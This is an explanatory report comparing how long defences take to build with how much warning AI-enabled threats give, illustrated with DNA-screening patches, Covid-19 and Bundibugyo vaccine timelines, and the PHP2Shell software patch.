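# Countermeasure lead times and warning times for AI-enabled threats

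## What are a defence's lead time and a threat's warning time?

A countermeasure is a defence against a danger, such as a vaccine for a virus, a patch for a flaw in a program, or a filter that flags suspicious orders at a company that makes DNA. Building one takes time, and the danger may arrive first. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes this problem more pressing because a new model may give people hacking or biological skills they lacked, sometimes only months after its developers first saw those skills in a test.

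Suppose that a defence takes ten months to build and that the threat gives five months' notice. The ten months are the defence's *lead time*: the time from the decision to build it until it protects the people or systems that need it. The five months are the threat's *warning time*, which runs from the first signal that would justify starting work until serious harm begins. Subtract one from the other and five months remain. This is the *gap*, the period of harm without the defence. If the warning time is the longer of the two, the gap is zero. With L for lead time and W for warning time:

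G = max(0, L − W)

The ten months come from a real case. Companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests so that people can't just buy the genes for a toxin. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* describes how Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, and a colleague asked whether AI protein-design tools could rework toxic proteins to get past this screening. They found that the tools could, and the team spent ten months on a "patch" that went to DNA synthesis companies worldwide. The five months come from cybersecurity. *Open-weight* models, which anyone can download, run and modify, trail *frontier* models, the most capable of their date, by four to seven months on hacking tests, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Barry's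 newer estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is six to seven months. AISI warns against applying its figure to other capabilities, so combining the two numbers here only illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't describe an actual emergency.

The gap is also a minimum, because it assumes that somebody decides to build the defence on the day the signal arrives. If the decision takes two months, the defence is ready in month twelve and the harm has gone on for seven months instead of five.

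### From a test result to harm

An AI-enabled threat passes through several stages before it causes harm. First, a frontier model shows the necessary capability, usually in a test. The capability then becomes widely available, somebody tries to use it, and some attempts succeed. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides a similar path into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Its example is spear phishing, which is fraudulent email aimed at a particular victim. A criminal uses a model to write the emails (use), gets into an arms manufacturer's files (initial harm) and sells the files to a state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses (impact).

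The time between one step and the next varies. A capability can become widely available slowly, as costs fall, or much faster, through a leak. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Meta gave researchers access to its Llama model on request, and a week later someone had put it online.

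There is also a gap between showing a capability in a test and using it in an attack. In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with serious protections and no deliberately planted way in. Both succeeded in every run they completed, and the newer one, GPT-6.2 Astra, needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. No security staff were watching the network, its software patches dated from before September 2026, and a mistake in the router's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but cautioned that it does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation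 today.

For someone planning a defence, a result like this is a signal. No harm has followed, but the warning time has started. It may have started late, because the older GPT-6 Astra also solved the network, so the capability existed before the test revealed it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would crack it. GPT-6.2 Astra got in on its first attempt. Anyone who had planned around AISI's prediction would have counted on months of warning they did not have.

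Warning time can also be counted from other starting points. Bernardi and colleagues list information that can come before a model exists (reports of very large training runs), before its release (tests for dangerous capabilities), during its use, and after an incident. Earlier information leaves more time to respond, but a forecast from a training run is much vaguer than a test result. A planner who waits for the first incident has almost no warning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that security policy should respond to demonstrations of capability, because demonstration, practical deployment and wider social change may each happen on a different timetable. It also concedes that the three are hard to separate in practice.

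People can disagree just as much about when the warning time ends. At the end of October 2026, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described a run of critical vulnerability disclosures, which people had begun to call "Black October", as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise. But he also thought that reports of overstretched incident responders looked like "the system working", and he doubted that thefts from cryptocurrency firms were good evidence of new harm, because such thefts have a long history. A disclosed flaw gives attackers an opportunity. Whether a large number of such flaws already counts as serious harm depends on the definition, so people with different definitions will report different warning times for the same events.

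### From a decision to protection

A defender moves from the signal to a decision, then through design, testing, authorisation and production to use. Some stages can overlap. For instance, makers of Covid-19 vaccines began manufacturing at commercial scale before they knew whether their products would be approved. The decision can take longer than all the later stages combined. Bernardi and colleagues note that decades passed between the harms of smoking becoming widely understood and the measures that reduced smoking.

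Published figures rarely cover the whole sequence. The best-known one for vaccines is 326 days, from 11 January 2020, when the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus became available, to the first emergency authorisation of a vaccine (CEPI, *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days*, 2022). On day 326, most of the people that vaccine could have protected were still unprotected, and 1.6 million people had died. CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, funds vaccine development. Its 100-day target for the next pandemic has a different start and finish, and the first doses would go to the groups at highest risk while evidence and supplies build up for everyone else.

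| Count | Starts | Stops | Still to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First Covid-19 vaccine, 326 days (CEPI) | Release of the viral sequence | First emergency authorisation | Making and delivering most of the doses |
| Target for the next pandemic, 100 days (CEPI) | Recognition of a pandemic pathogen | First authorisation, with manufacturing at scale | Roll-out beyond the highest-risk groups |
| DNA-screening patch, ten months (Microsoft) | Start of the team's work on the risk | Distribution to DNA synthesis companies | Any installation the companies had not finished |
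| Lead time as defined here | Decision to build | Protection of those who need it | Nothing |

An authorised product protects people only once it reaches them, and delivery remains a weak point. Six years after Covid-19 became an international emergency, Devex's *When the next global health crisis strikes, will we be ready* concludes that the world still cannot guarantee that vaccines, tests and treatments will reach people fairly within 100 days of a new threat. Any figure that stops at authorisation or release therefore understates both the lead time and the gap between it and the warning time.

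### Tailored and broad defences

A *tailored defence* works against a single identified threat, as a vaccine does against one virus or a patch against one software flaw. Much of the work on it cannot begin before a signal, because its developers need to know what the threat is. A *broad defence* works against many threats, and its developers don't need to know which will come. A good protective mask filters out airborne germs of every kind, and network segmentation, which divides a computer network into compartments, slows down an intruder whatever flaw let them in. Broad defences also have lead times, but work on them can begin before any signal.

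Some biosecurity writers take this as a reason to put broad defences first. In a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), the biologist Kevin Esvelt notes that viruses can spread faster than anyone can distribute vaccines or antivirals. He wants reliable powered respirators for all essential workers, along with untargeted sequencing, which reads whatever genetic material is in a sample and so can detect a germ nobody was looking for. *The four pillars*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that attackers have too many options for anyone to prepare a separate defence against each. The Soviet weapons programme, for example, attempted hybrids of smallpox and Ebola and worked on plague that resisted more than 15 kinds of antibiotic. The essay still keeps a place for tailored defences, because one of its pillars is rapid medical countermeasures. Asimov Press' *Day Zero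 Antivirals for Future Pandemics* looks for a middle option in drugs that are ready when an outbreak starts, since even a 100-day vaccine could come too late for a virus that spreads like the Omicron variant of Covid-19.

A defender might put off building a tailored defence for two reasons. The threat may never come, in which case waiting saves the whole cost. A defence built early may also fit the threat poorly. A vaccine designed around a guess may do little against the virus that actually appears, and nobody can write a patch for a flaw that nobody has found. The *value of waiting* is what a defender gains by deferring a costly commitment until they know more about whether they need it, and in what form. Delay also lets some harm through, and whether the gain outweighs that harm depends on the gap and on how much the defender can expect to learn in the meantime.

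### The adaptation buffer

For AI misuse, part of the warning time comes from the delay between a capability appearing in frontier models and becoming widely available. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this delay an *adaptation buffer* in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. During it, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

Toner bases her argument on the fact that training the best model of the day costs more each year, while matching any fixed level of performance costs less. A government can therefore monitor the most advanced models by tracking a few very large computing clusters, but to stop one dangerous ability from spreading, it would have to monitor more people and smaller machines every year. Toner compares this to nuclear weapons needing less and less uranium, until the traces in the soil make anyone with a large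 plot of land a suspect. She concludes that indefinite restriction would be invasive and ineffective, and that society should use the time before such abilities spread to build defences.

She sees two ways to lengthen the warning time. Developers can delay its end by keeping new frontier models private for a time, so that open equivalents follow months or years later. Better forecasts of which dangerous capabilities are coming can make it start earlier. Her example of such forecasting is the uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people with a task such as making a biological weapon. In the ten-month example, a release two months later and a forecast three months earlier would together close the gap, provided that attackers wait for the release and somebody acts on the forecast.

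Toner acknowledges that this may not be enough. She is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances so fast that several new kinds of misuse arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil. Even a single threat might leave too short a buffer or require changes that are too hard to make. She also raises the possibility that a new technique will suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. The capability would then be widely available on the day somebody first demonstrates it, so there would be no buffer to lengthen.

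The buffer also differs from warning time, because it ends when a capability becomes widely available, and serious harm may come sooner or later than that. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) point out in *Beyond Glasswing* that a hostile state could develop or steal frontier cyber capabilities without waiting for an open-weight release. They favour restricting early access to the most capable models, but acknowledge that this delays useful products for the public, makes it harder for outsiders to check developers' claims, and sharpens the divide between those with access and those without.

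Their larger complaint is that a buffer provides time but no plan for using it. They cite China, where strict controls kept Covid-19 out for about two years. But the country's vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones and many vulnerable elderly people did not take them, so a wave of deaths followed when the controls ended. In cyber defence, Ee and Kraprayoon argue, somebody has to choose which organisations to help first, turn a capable model into a tool that a hospital or water utility can run, and then get it to them. These are the last steps of a defence, and headline figures tend to exclude them.

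### Avoid, defend, remedy

While the buffer concerns when to prepare, Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to sort out what to prepare. They distinguish *adaptation*, which reduces the harm expected from an AI capability at a given level of spread, from measures that change which capabilities exist and who gets them. Adaptation can work through avoidance, which makes a harmful use harder or less worthwhile to attempt; defence, which stops an attempt from succeeding; or remedy, which limits the damage after one has succeeded. Against a terrorist cyberattack on a power grid, avoidance might mean international agreements on tracking and prosecuting the terrorists, defence might mean AI tools that find and patch flaws, and remedy might mean backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

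The framework bears on lead times because each of these has its own deadline. A law that deters attackers has to exist before they decide whether to attack, while a compensation scheme can start paying weeks after a theft. But a measure's category alone does not determine its deadline. Backup generators count as a remedy, yet they only help if they are already in the hospital when the power fails. The same threat can therefore leave a gap for one measure but not for another. Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples as illustrations and make no claim about how well any would work.

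They describe adaptation as a cycle of identifying and assessing a risk, finding and evaluating possible responses, then putting the chosen ones in place and measuring the results. Societies have often started this cycle only after the harm was obvious. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a companion essay for general readers, gives the example of road deaths, which rose with the number of cars and began to fall around 1970 as seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving took effect. People died throughout the very long gap between the harm appearing and these changes taking effect.

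A lead time longer than the warning time does not prove that defences are inadequate. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a similar mismatch as τ_AI < τ_response, where τ_AI is the typical interval between consequential capability changes reaching deployment and τ_response is the time people need to assess a change and put an adequate response in place. They argue that this inequality does not by itself show that safeguards are inadequate, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour and a developer can hold a system back until better controls are ready. Although τ_AI runs from one change to the next and warning time runs from signal to harm, the same caution applies to warning times, since a five-month delay in a tailored defence does little damage if a broad one is already working.

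A developer can hold a system back only while it still controls that system. AISI notes that once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can withdraw the model and users can strip out its safeguards. From then on, any protection during the gap has to come from restrictions and broad defences that were already in place.

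## How long does it take to field a vaccine against a new pathogen?

The first Covid-19 vaccine was authorised in 326 days, but others that CEPI studied took up to 706. Governments and vaccine funders have since adopted a target of 100 days, which an outbreak of a rare ebolavirus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) tested in 2026. More than 200 days after the first case report, researchers there had only just begun studying whether a vaccine made for that virus prevents the disease.

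### The 100 Days Mission

The target started with CEPI. In February 2021 Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, asked the G7 leaders to explore how tests, treatments and vaccines could arrive sooner in the next health crisis. A group of experts led by Patrick Vallance, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, expanded CEPI's goal into a wider plan, the 100 Days Mission. The leaders welcomed the plan at their Carbis Bay summit that June, according to the G7 Chief Scientific Advisers' *100 Days Mission First Implementation Report* (2021). The G20 later supported it too.

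The Mission's backers count the 100 days from different events. CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* starts the count when somebody recognises the threat. Another CEPI page, *The Global Pandemic Preparedness Summit*, starts it when scientists sequence the virus. The G7 version starts it when the World Health Organization (WHO) declares a Public Health Emergency of International Concern. The Covid-19 sequence came out 19 days before that declaration, so the same vaccine took 326 days from the sequence and 307 from the declaration. A lead time runs from the decision to build, which may fall a little after any of these dates.

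The end point is less disputed than the start. By day 100, the vaccine should have an emergency authorisation and be ready for production at scale, but very few doses may exist by then.

### Where the 326 days went

The G7 advisers' report includes a timeline of the Covid-19 response that mostly follows the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, the first that a strict regulator authorised. The timeline starts at WHO's declaration, so adding 19 days to each entry gives the time from the sequence, which can be compared with CEPI's plan for the next pandemic.

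| Stage | First Covid-19 vaccine | CEPI's 100-day plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the sequence to the first human trial | 103 days | about 5 weeks |
| Human trials | 200 days | about 8 weeks |
| From trial results to authorisation | 23 days | about 1 week |
| Total | 326 days | 98 days |

Very little of the first 103 days can have been spent on design. Moderna designed its own Covid-19 vaccine in 36 hours, which limits how much time faster design could save, with or without AI. The rest of that stage includes making a first batch fit for human use, testing it in animals and getting permission for a trial.

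Trials took much longer. The company first compared four candidates for safety and immune response in a combined Phase 1/2 trial. After 95 days it moved one into a Phase 2/3 trial, which tests whether vaccinated people fall ill less often than others. Another 105 days passed before enough participants had caught Covid-19 to show that the vaccine worked.

CEPI's plan would save 228 days in total, 144 of them in the trials. Most of the saving in trials depends on regulators authorising the vaccine for the highest-risk groups once it has produced a good immune response, before anyone knows how many infections it prevents. Trials would continue during the roll-out. If regulators still require a completed Phase 3 trial, CEPI estimates that the best current methods would take 250 to 300 days, even with a vaccine technology already in use and experience of a related virus.

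Authorising a vaccine early is risky because the vaccine can trigger antibodies and still protect poorly, and a short trial can miss a rare side effect. CEPI accepts that its plan carries new clinical risks and says the world should adopt it only with the right safeguards, which regulators would have to work out before a pandemic.

The Covid-19 vaccine developers also had a long head start that isn't counted in the 326 days. Researchers had first tried an mRNA vaccine in people about 16 years earlier. Four years before the pandemic, others had published the structure of a human coronavirus's spike protein in the shape it takes before the virus enters a cell. Work on the related viruses behind SARS and MERS had also given developers some idea of what to target. For a virus from an unfamiliar family, 326 days would be an optimistic estimate.

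### What a vaccine in 100 days would have saved

A vaccine in April 2020 would have arrived when the world had recorded just over 2 million Covid-19 cases. By December, according to CEPI's *What will it take?*, the total was almost 70 million. Estimating how many deaths the earlier vaccine would have prevented requires a model, and the main one is in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024).

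Their model moves people from susceptible through exposed and infectious to recovered, with vaccination protecting some of them. The team fitted it separately to each country's excess deaths (deaths above the normal level) because official Covid-19 figures miss many deaths. From the fit, they estimated how easily the virus would have spread at each date if nobody had been immune. They then simulated the pandemic again with vaccination starting on 20 April 2020, 100 days after the release of the virus's genetic sequence. Every country started 232 days earlier than it really did but vaccinated at its historical pace. They left out China.

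If governments had kept their restrictions exactly as they were, the earlier vaccine would have prevented 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021, or 57% of the excess deaths in that period. People usually quote this figure, but governments with a vaccine are unlikely to have kept schools and businesses closed for as long as governments without one. When the model lets each country lift its restrictions over the two months after it reaches a vaccination target, the earlier vaccine prevents 5.76 million deaths (95% credible interval 4.91 to 6.81 million), and the average country has 70 fewer days of restrictions. A slower reopening that puts schools first prevents 7.12 million deaths.

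Of the 8.33 million lives in the estimate, 4.80 million are in lower-middle-income countries. Many of these countries, including India, had vaccinated few people when the Delta variant arrived in 2021. High-income countries account for 1.33 million, because their actual vaccination campaigns prevented most of the deaths that vaccines could prevent. Low-income countries account for 0.26 million, because their populations are smaller and younger.

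Two assumptions probably make all these numbers too high. First, the model starts the whole campaign 232 days earlier but assumes that doses arrive in the spring of 2020 as fast as they did the following winter. By that winter manufacturers had been producing vaccine at their own risk for months, whereas the Mission's goal is only that production can begin. Second, the model assumes that the earlier vaccine would have matched the measured efficacy of the real ones. A vaccine authorised on immune response alone could have been less effective.

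Barnsley and colleagues discuss other uncertainties that could raise or lower the estimate. People might have taken fewer precautions if they knew a vaccine was coming, and earlier vaccination could have sped up or slowed down the evolution of new variants. CEPI helped fund the study, which evaluates CEPI's own target, though the researchers say they had full freedom in its design. The 5.76 million figure is a better guide than the 8.33 million, but it still assumes that the Mission delivers large numbers of doses on day 100.

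### What has to exist before day one

CEPI's 100-day plan depends on a great deal of earlier work. It starts from a library of prototype vaccines, with at least one well-studied example for each dangerous virus family, so that developers only have to adapt one to the new virus. Trial sites need agreed protocols and staff who can start at once. Laboratories need a blood marker that predicts protection sooner than the usual 14 to 21 days after a dose. Some factories have to stay "warm", with reserved capacity they can switch to a new product within days. Someone also has to detect the outbreak and identify the virus early.

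Most of this can be built without knowing which virus will come, as with a broad defence, but the final vaccine is still tailored to the virus. The Mission moves as much of the work as possible to before the signal, so that it doesn't count towards the lead time.

The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS) tracks progress on the 100 Days Mission. Its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report*, from January 2026, calls the target "not yet achievable in many areas". Only three vaccine candidates for the priority diseases had moved up a trial phase since the previous year's review. One each for Ebola and Rift Valley fever entered Phase 2, and one for mpox entered Phase 3. IPPS's *100 Days Mission Scorecard 3.0* adds that most candidates never get beyond Phase 1. Research funding for priority diseases other than Covid-19 fell by 29% in the 2024 financial year, and funding for Ebola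 fell by 37%. Most of the money came from the United States government, which cancelled 22 mRNA projects in August 2025.

The January report also warned that nobody had properly tested the systems for starting and coordinating a rapid response, and a test came a little over three months later.

### The Bundibugyo outbreak

Bundibugyo virus is one of several related viruses that cause Ebola disease. Scientists first identified it in 2007 in Uganda's Bundibugyo district. People catch it through direct contact with the blood or body fluids of someone who is ill or has died from it. It killed about 30% of patients in the 2007 outbreak and 50% in another in 2012, according to CEPI's *Ebola Bundibugyo*. When it reappeared in 2026, there was no approved vaccine, and the few candidates had undergone only limited laboratory and animal testing.

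WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May. Lurie and Kelland's *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* puts the first report to WHO 12 days earlier, which is 5 May. The table gives the count from each date.

| Event in 2026 | Days from first report | Days from declaration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WHO receives the first report, 5 May | 0 | −12 |
| WHO declares an emergency, 17 May | 12 | 0 |
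| CEPI has activated its six networks, by 20 May | 15 | 3 |
| First person receives Oxford's vaccine, about 24 July | 80 | 68 |
| First person receives Moderna's vaccine, 4 August | 91 | 79 |
| The Mission's day 100, 25 August | 112 | 100 |
| Efficacy trial starts with an older Ebola vaccine, between 13 and 31 October | 161–179 | 149–167 |
| Oxford's vaccine joins the efficacy trial, 30 November | 209 | 197 |

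The dates of the first doses are accurate to within a day or two. Lurie and Kelland's figure of 80 days implies a first dose on 24 July, but Gavi's *The world’s first Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine has entered human trials* appeared on 23 July. CEPI and IPPS give dates one day apart for Moderna's first dose.

The response started very fast. Within three days of the declaration, CEPI had activated six networks it had set up in advance, covering immunology laboratories, animal testing, epidemiology, manufacturing, clinical research and regulation. Within two weeks it had funded three vaccines based on different technologies. CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) reports that the Serum Institute of India, which makes the vaccine designed at the University of Oxford, produced enough for the first trials in two weeks. Those two weeks are counted from when the manufacturer had received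 the essential materials, so they exclude the time the materials took to arrive.

On day 100, two candidates were in Phase 1 trials and none had authorisation. Counting from the first report makes day 100 fall earlier, on 13 August, but does not change that result. It lengthens the time to the first human dose from 68 days to 80. The choice of start date matters far more in other outbreaks. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, 138 days passed between the first report and WHO's declaration. A vaccine authorised 100 days after the declaration would have met the G7's target, even though it arrived 238 days after the first report.

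The Bundibugyo response started faster than the Covid-19 response but then fell behind. Oxford's Bundibugyo vaccine reached its first human dose 68 days after WHO's declaration, 16 days sooner than Pfizer-BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine (84 days). It reached an efficacy trial 197 days after the declaration, 18 days later than Pfizer-BioNTech's (179 days). Oxford's vaccine fell behind because it took 129 days to go from first dose to efficacy trial, compared with 95 for Pfizer-BioNTech's.

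Fighting in the region may have slowed the middle stage, but it did not prevent clinical trials. CEPI's deputy chief executive, Aurélia Nguyen, told Kelland of more than 100 armed groups (*Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission*), yet researchers testing two treatments in patients with the same disease had enrolled 200 people within 14 weeks of the outbreak's declaration (IPPS, *100 Days Mission clock*, 2026). Those treatments already existed, whereas the vaccine developers had to collect Phase 1 data, submit it to WHO's advisers and obtain approval from the Congolese regulator. Money was also short, and in August CEPI was still appealing for $128 million and warning that late-stage trials would otherwise be delayed.

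Nguyen said early on that a vaccine within 100 days was unlikely. She described the outbreak as a "real-world stress test" of the Mission and said missing the target would not be a failure, because the world had not yet built everything the target depends on. That is fair, and CEPI's plan always made the 100 days conditional on preparation. But a lead-time estimate has to reflect the preparation that exists, and with that preparation the world had reached Phase 1 by day 100.

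### What was missing on day one

Filoviruses, the family that includes the ebolaviruses and Marburg virus, should have been one of the easier cases. Funders had supported research on them for more than a decade, since the West African epidemic. When the Bundibugyo outbreak began, researchers already had vaccine designs for related viruses, blood samples from survivors and laboratory tests they could adapt. A researcher at the Uganda Virus Research Institute told CEPI that without this earlier investment the team would have been "just observing".

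Even so, CEPI lists several gaps. Nobody had substantial data on a Bundibugyo vaccine made with any of the rapid technologies. Researchers could not measure an immune response quickly, although the eight-week trial in CEPI's plan depends on doing so. The animal-testing network lacked enough of the right capacity at first and had to find new partners. The laboratory network had the tests, reagents and survivor samples, but laboratories had to wait for samples held in other countries because nobody had negotiated the agreements needed to move them.

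Some of these shortages would take years of research to fix, but lawyers and officials could have drawn up and signed the agreements at any time before May. CEPI says such delays are "as much governance as logistics", and wants transfer agreements and secure transport arranged before the next outbreak. It also wants laboratories, manufacturers and regulators to rehearse together so that they find these faults before an emergency.

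The outbreak's warning time was 19 years if counted from the 2007 outbreak, but almost nothing if counted from the report of 5 May, when people were already falling ill. Nobody took a vaccine against this virus into human trials during those 19 years. For most of that period, spending the money elsewhere seemed reasonable, because only two outbreaks were on record and other ebolaviruses caused far more illness. CEPI concludes that funders should prepare for whole virus families instead of one pathogen at a time.

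### Borrowing a vaccine from a related virus

The only licensed vaccine available was Ervebo, which protects against Zaire ebolavirus, the species behind the West African epidemic, and was already stockpiled for emergencies. WHO's advisers on candidate vaccines did not favour it in May, but on 31 July they recommended a Phase 3 trial after new data suggested it might also protect against Bundibugyo.

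That evidence came from laboratory and animal tests, as Associated Press' *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026) explains. It didn't show that Ervebo would protect people. In mid-August, a group advising the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) found no reliable evidence of clinical efficacy, and the manufacturer, MSD, had no safety or efficacy data of its own for this use. The group still recommended Ervebo for contacts of patients within a trial and for front-line workers under a study protocol. The stockpile's managers released 20,000 doses for the trial and 50,000 for health and other front-line workers.

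The case for testing Ervebo against Bundibugyo was mainly that it could save time. Ervebo had already been manufactured, licensed and tested for safety years before, so a positive trial could lead to wider use sooner than for a new product. If the trial failed, health workers would know not to rely on the vaccine. Distributing it without a trial would have been faster still, but nobody would have known whether it was helping. WHO's advisers still expected a vaccine matched to Bundibugyo to work best, and CEPI asked how using Ervebo first might affect people's later access to the matched vaccines.

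Ervebo's path to the trial also shows how long the non-scientific stages can take, because nobody had to invent or scale up anything. On 13 October, 149 days after the emergency declaration and 74 days after the advisers changed their minds, CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026) still gave the trial's start as "in the coming weeks", subject to ethical and regulatory approval. About half of the 149 days passed before the advisers changed their minds, so the trial could perhaps have begun in the summer if the data on cross-protection had existed before the outbreak.

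### Where things stood in December 2026

The trial, called Tumaini, began with Ervebo later in October. It can test several vaccines at once. Researchers enrol the contacts of people with confirmed infections, an approach called ring vaccination because it aims to surround each case with protected people. Oxford's vaccine joined on 30 November, when the first participants received it in Bunia, in the eastern province of Ituri. Moderna's was due to follow shortly, and doses were already in the country, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026).

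By then the DRC had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths. A day later, the Associated Press put the deaths above 6,000 and called it the fastest-growing Ebola outbreak in history. No vaccine against Bundibugyo had been approved, and nobody knew when one would be available or what it would cost.

Pfizer-BioNTech's efficacy trial took 105 days to produce a result. If the trial of Oxford's vaccine took as long, it would produce a result in mid-March 2027, about 300 days after the declaration. This estimate is rough, because how long a trial takes depends on how many participants are exposed to the virus, and Ebola spreads very differently from Covid-19. If the outbreak shrinks, the trial will take longer.

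### From authorisation to protection

After a result in March, the vaccine would still have to be produced, delivered and accepted. Covid-19 vaccination outside trials began on 8 December 2020 (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022, *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*), only six days after the first authorisation, but supply fell far short of what the world needed. An agreement with the South African company Biovac to supply doses for Africa came 231 days after the first authorisation.

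By the end of 2021, more than 40 countries had missed the 20% coverage target set by the vaccine-sharing scheme COVAX, and more than 90 had missed WHO's 40% target. Watson and colleagues estimate that in low-income countries, meeting the 20% target would have increased the number of deaths prevented by 45%, and meeting the 40% target would have more than doubled it. The wait for vaccines after authorisation mattered greatly for people in those countries, and faster laboratory work would not have shortened it.

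Production may be less of an obstacle for Bundibugyo. The Serum Institute has already made about 620,000 doses of Oxford's vaccine for trials and wider use, without knowing whether it works, and the money spent on them will be lost if it fails. If the vaccine works, this supply could meet much of the need, because a ring campaign takes far fewer doses than vaccinating a whole population. Doctors Without Borders has called for the price to reflect manufacturing costs plus a reasonable margin.

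Delivery depends on things that a vaccine developer can't supply. CEPI's list of unfinished work includes deciding who is liable if a vaccine harms someone, reaching displaced people and refugees, finding out whether communities will accept the vaccines, and making sure countries can receive and use them. Ring vaccination also requires health workers to find patients' contacts. In August Lurie and Kelland judged surveillance and contact tracing in the DRC far too weak to support an effective roll-out. Associated Press' *Testing of Ebola vaccine begins in Congo* (2026) reports that in December new cases were still turning up among people whom nobody had been monitoring as contacts, and that most deaths were happening outside treatment centres.

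## How long does it take to find, fix and install a software patch?

Software patches cost almost nothing to copy, so they avoid the manufacturing delays that hold up vaccines, but they can still take months to protect anyone. In 2026 the developers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, took 71 days to turn a report of a critical flaw into a patch. Four weeks after its release, more than half of the exposed servers still lacked it.

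### The life of a flaw

Someone first has to find a flaw, confirm that an attacker could use it and report it privately to the maintainers, who look after the software's code. The maintainers write a fix, test that it doesn't break anything else and release it, usually on a date agreed with the finder so that attackers don't hear of the flaw first. Companies that build the code into their own products then have to pass the fix on to their customers, and each user has to install it.

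These stages vary too much from flaw to flaw for averages to be much use, but PHP's case is unusually well documented. *PHP2Shell* is the nickname of two flaws that can let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026), from the Japanese technology site @IT, gives the dates up to the release. The later figures come from Censys, a company that scans the internet, as reported in Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) and *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026).

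| Stage | What happened with PHP2Shell | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First sign | A developer working for the PHP Foundation notices the memory problem behind one of the flaws in 2024 | About two years before the report |
| Discovery and report | The security company Calif starts an audit on 30 July 2026 and reports a way to attack on 11 August | 12 days |
| Fix and release | Maintainers work on the fix until 21 October | 71 days |
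| Installation, first week | About a quarter of the services that reveal their version have the fix | Nearly a week |
| Installation, first month | More than half of the exposed servers still lack the fix on 19 November | 29 days so far |

The 71 days don't include the time the maintainers had already lost. In 2024 nobody had shown how to attack the memory problem, so the maintainers dealt with more obvious bugs first. Every proposed fix also either could have broken existing programs or would have forced changes on people who write PHP extensions. The security team wanted its members to agree on one fix, but they couldn't. The PHP Foundation has since called this a "structural failure" and is changing its rules to allow majority votes.

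The work kept growing after the report made the repair urgent. On 24 August the security company Wiz reported another way to attack, and on 18 September OpenAI reported more. The foundation has only one full-time employee, its executive director, who relies on 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026). Since July the security team had also dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

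If the warning time starts with the report of 11 August, it ended on day 73, with the first confirmed break-ins. A server patched on the day of the patch's release, day 71, had no gap, while one still unpatched on 19 November, day 100, had a gap of 27 days that was still growing. Both owners depended on the same patch from the same maintainers, so the whole difference came from installation.

Owners had far less warning than the maintainers. They learned of the flaws only on the evening of 20 October, less than a day before the patch and about three days before the break-ins. Anyone who had planned to install the patch at the next monthly maintenance session was probably too late.

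### Time-to-exploit and time to patch

*Time-to-exploit* is the time between a patch or public disclosure and the first known attack using the flaw. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates computer break-ins, averages this across the flaws it tracks. Its commonly quoted figure for 2018–19 is 63 days. Its report *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates a mean of −7 days for 2025, so on average the attack came a week before the patch. Defenders don't seem to have sped up in response. The median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43, according to figures commonly quoted from Verizon's annual breach reports.

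Mandiant's figure of −7 days is a mean across flaws that attackers used, while Verizon's 43 days is the median time organisations took to patch. Because these figures measure different things, the 50-day difference between them isn't how long the typical flaw, or any real flaw, leaves users exposed.

A negative mean also doesn't show that attackers got to most flaws before the patch. Suppose attackers use nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it. The mean is (9 × 5 − 115) / 10 = −7 days, although the patch came first in nine cases out of ten. Real gaps can be as long as the tenth. Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike, a security company, found Chinese hackers had been using a flaw in VMware's ESX software to hide their tracks in early 2026, months before the manufacturer fixed it in July. Defenders call such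 a flaw a *zero-day* because they have had no days to prepare.

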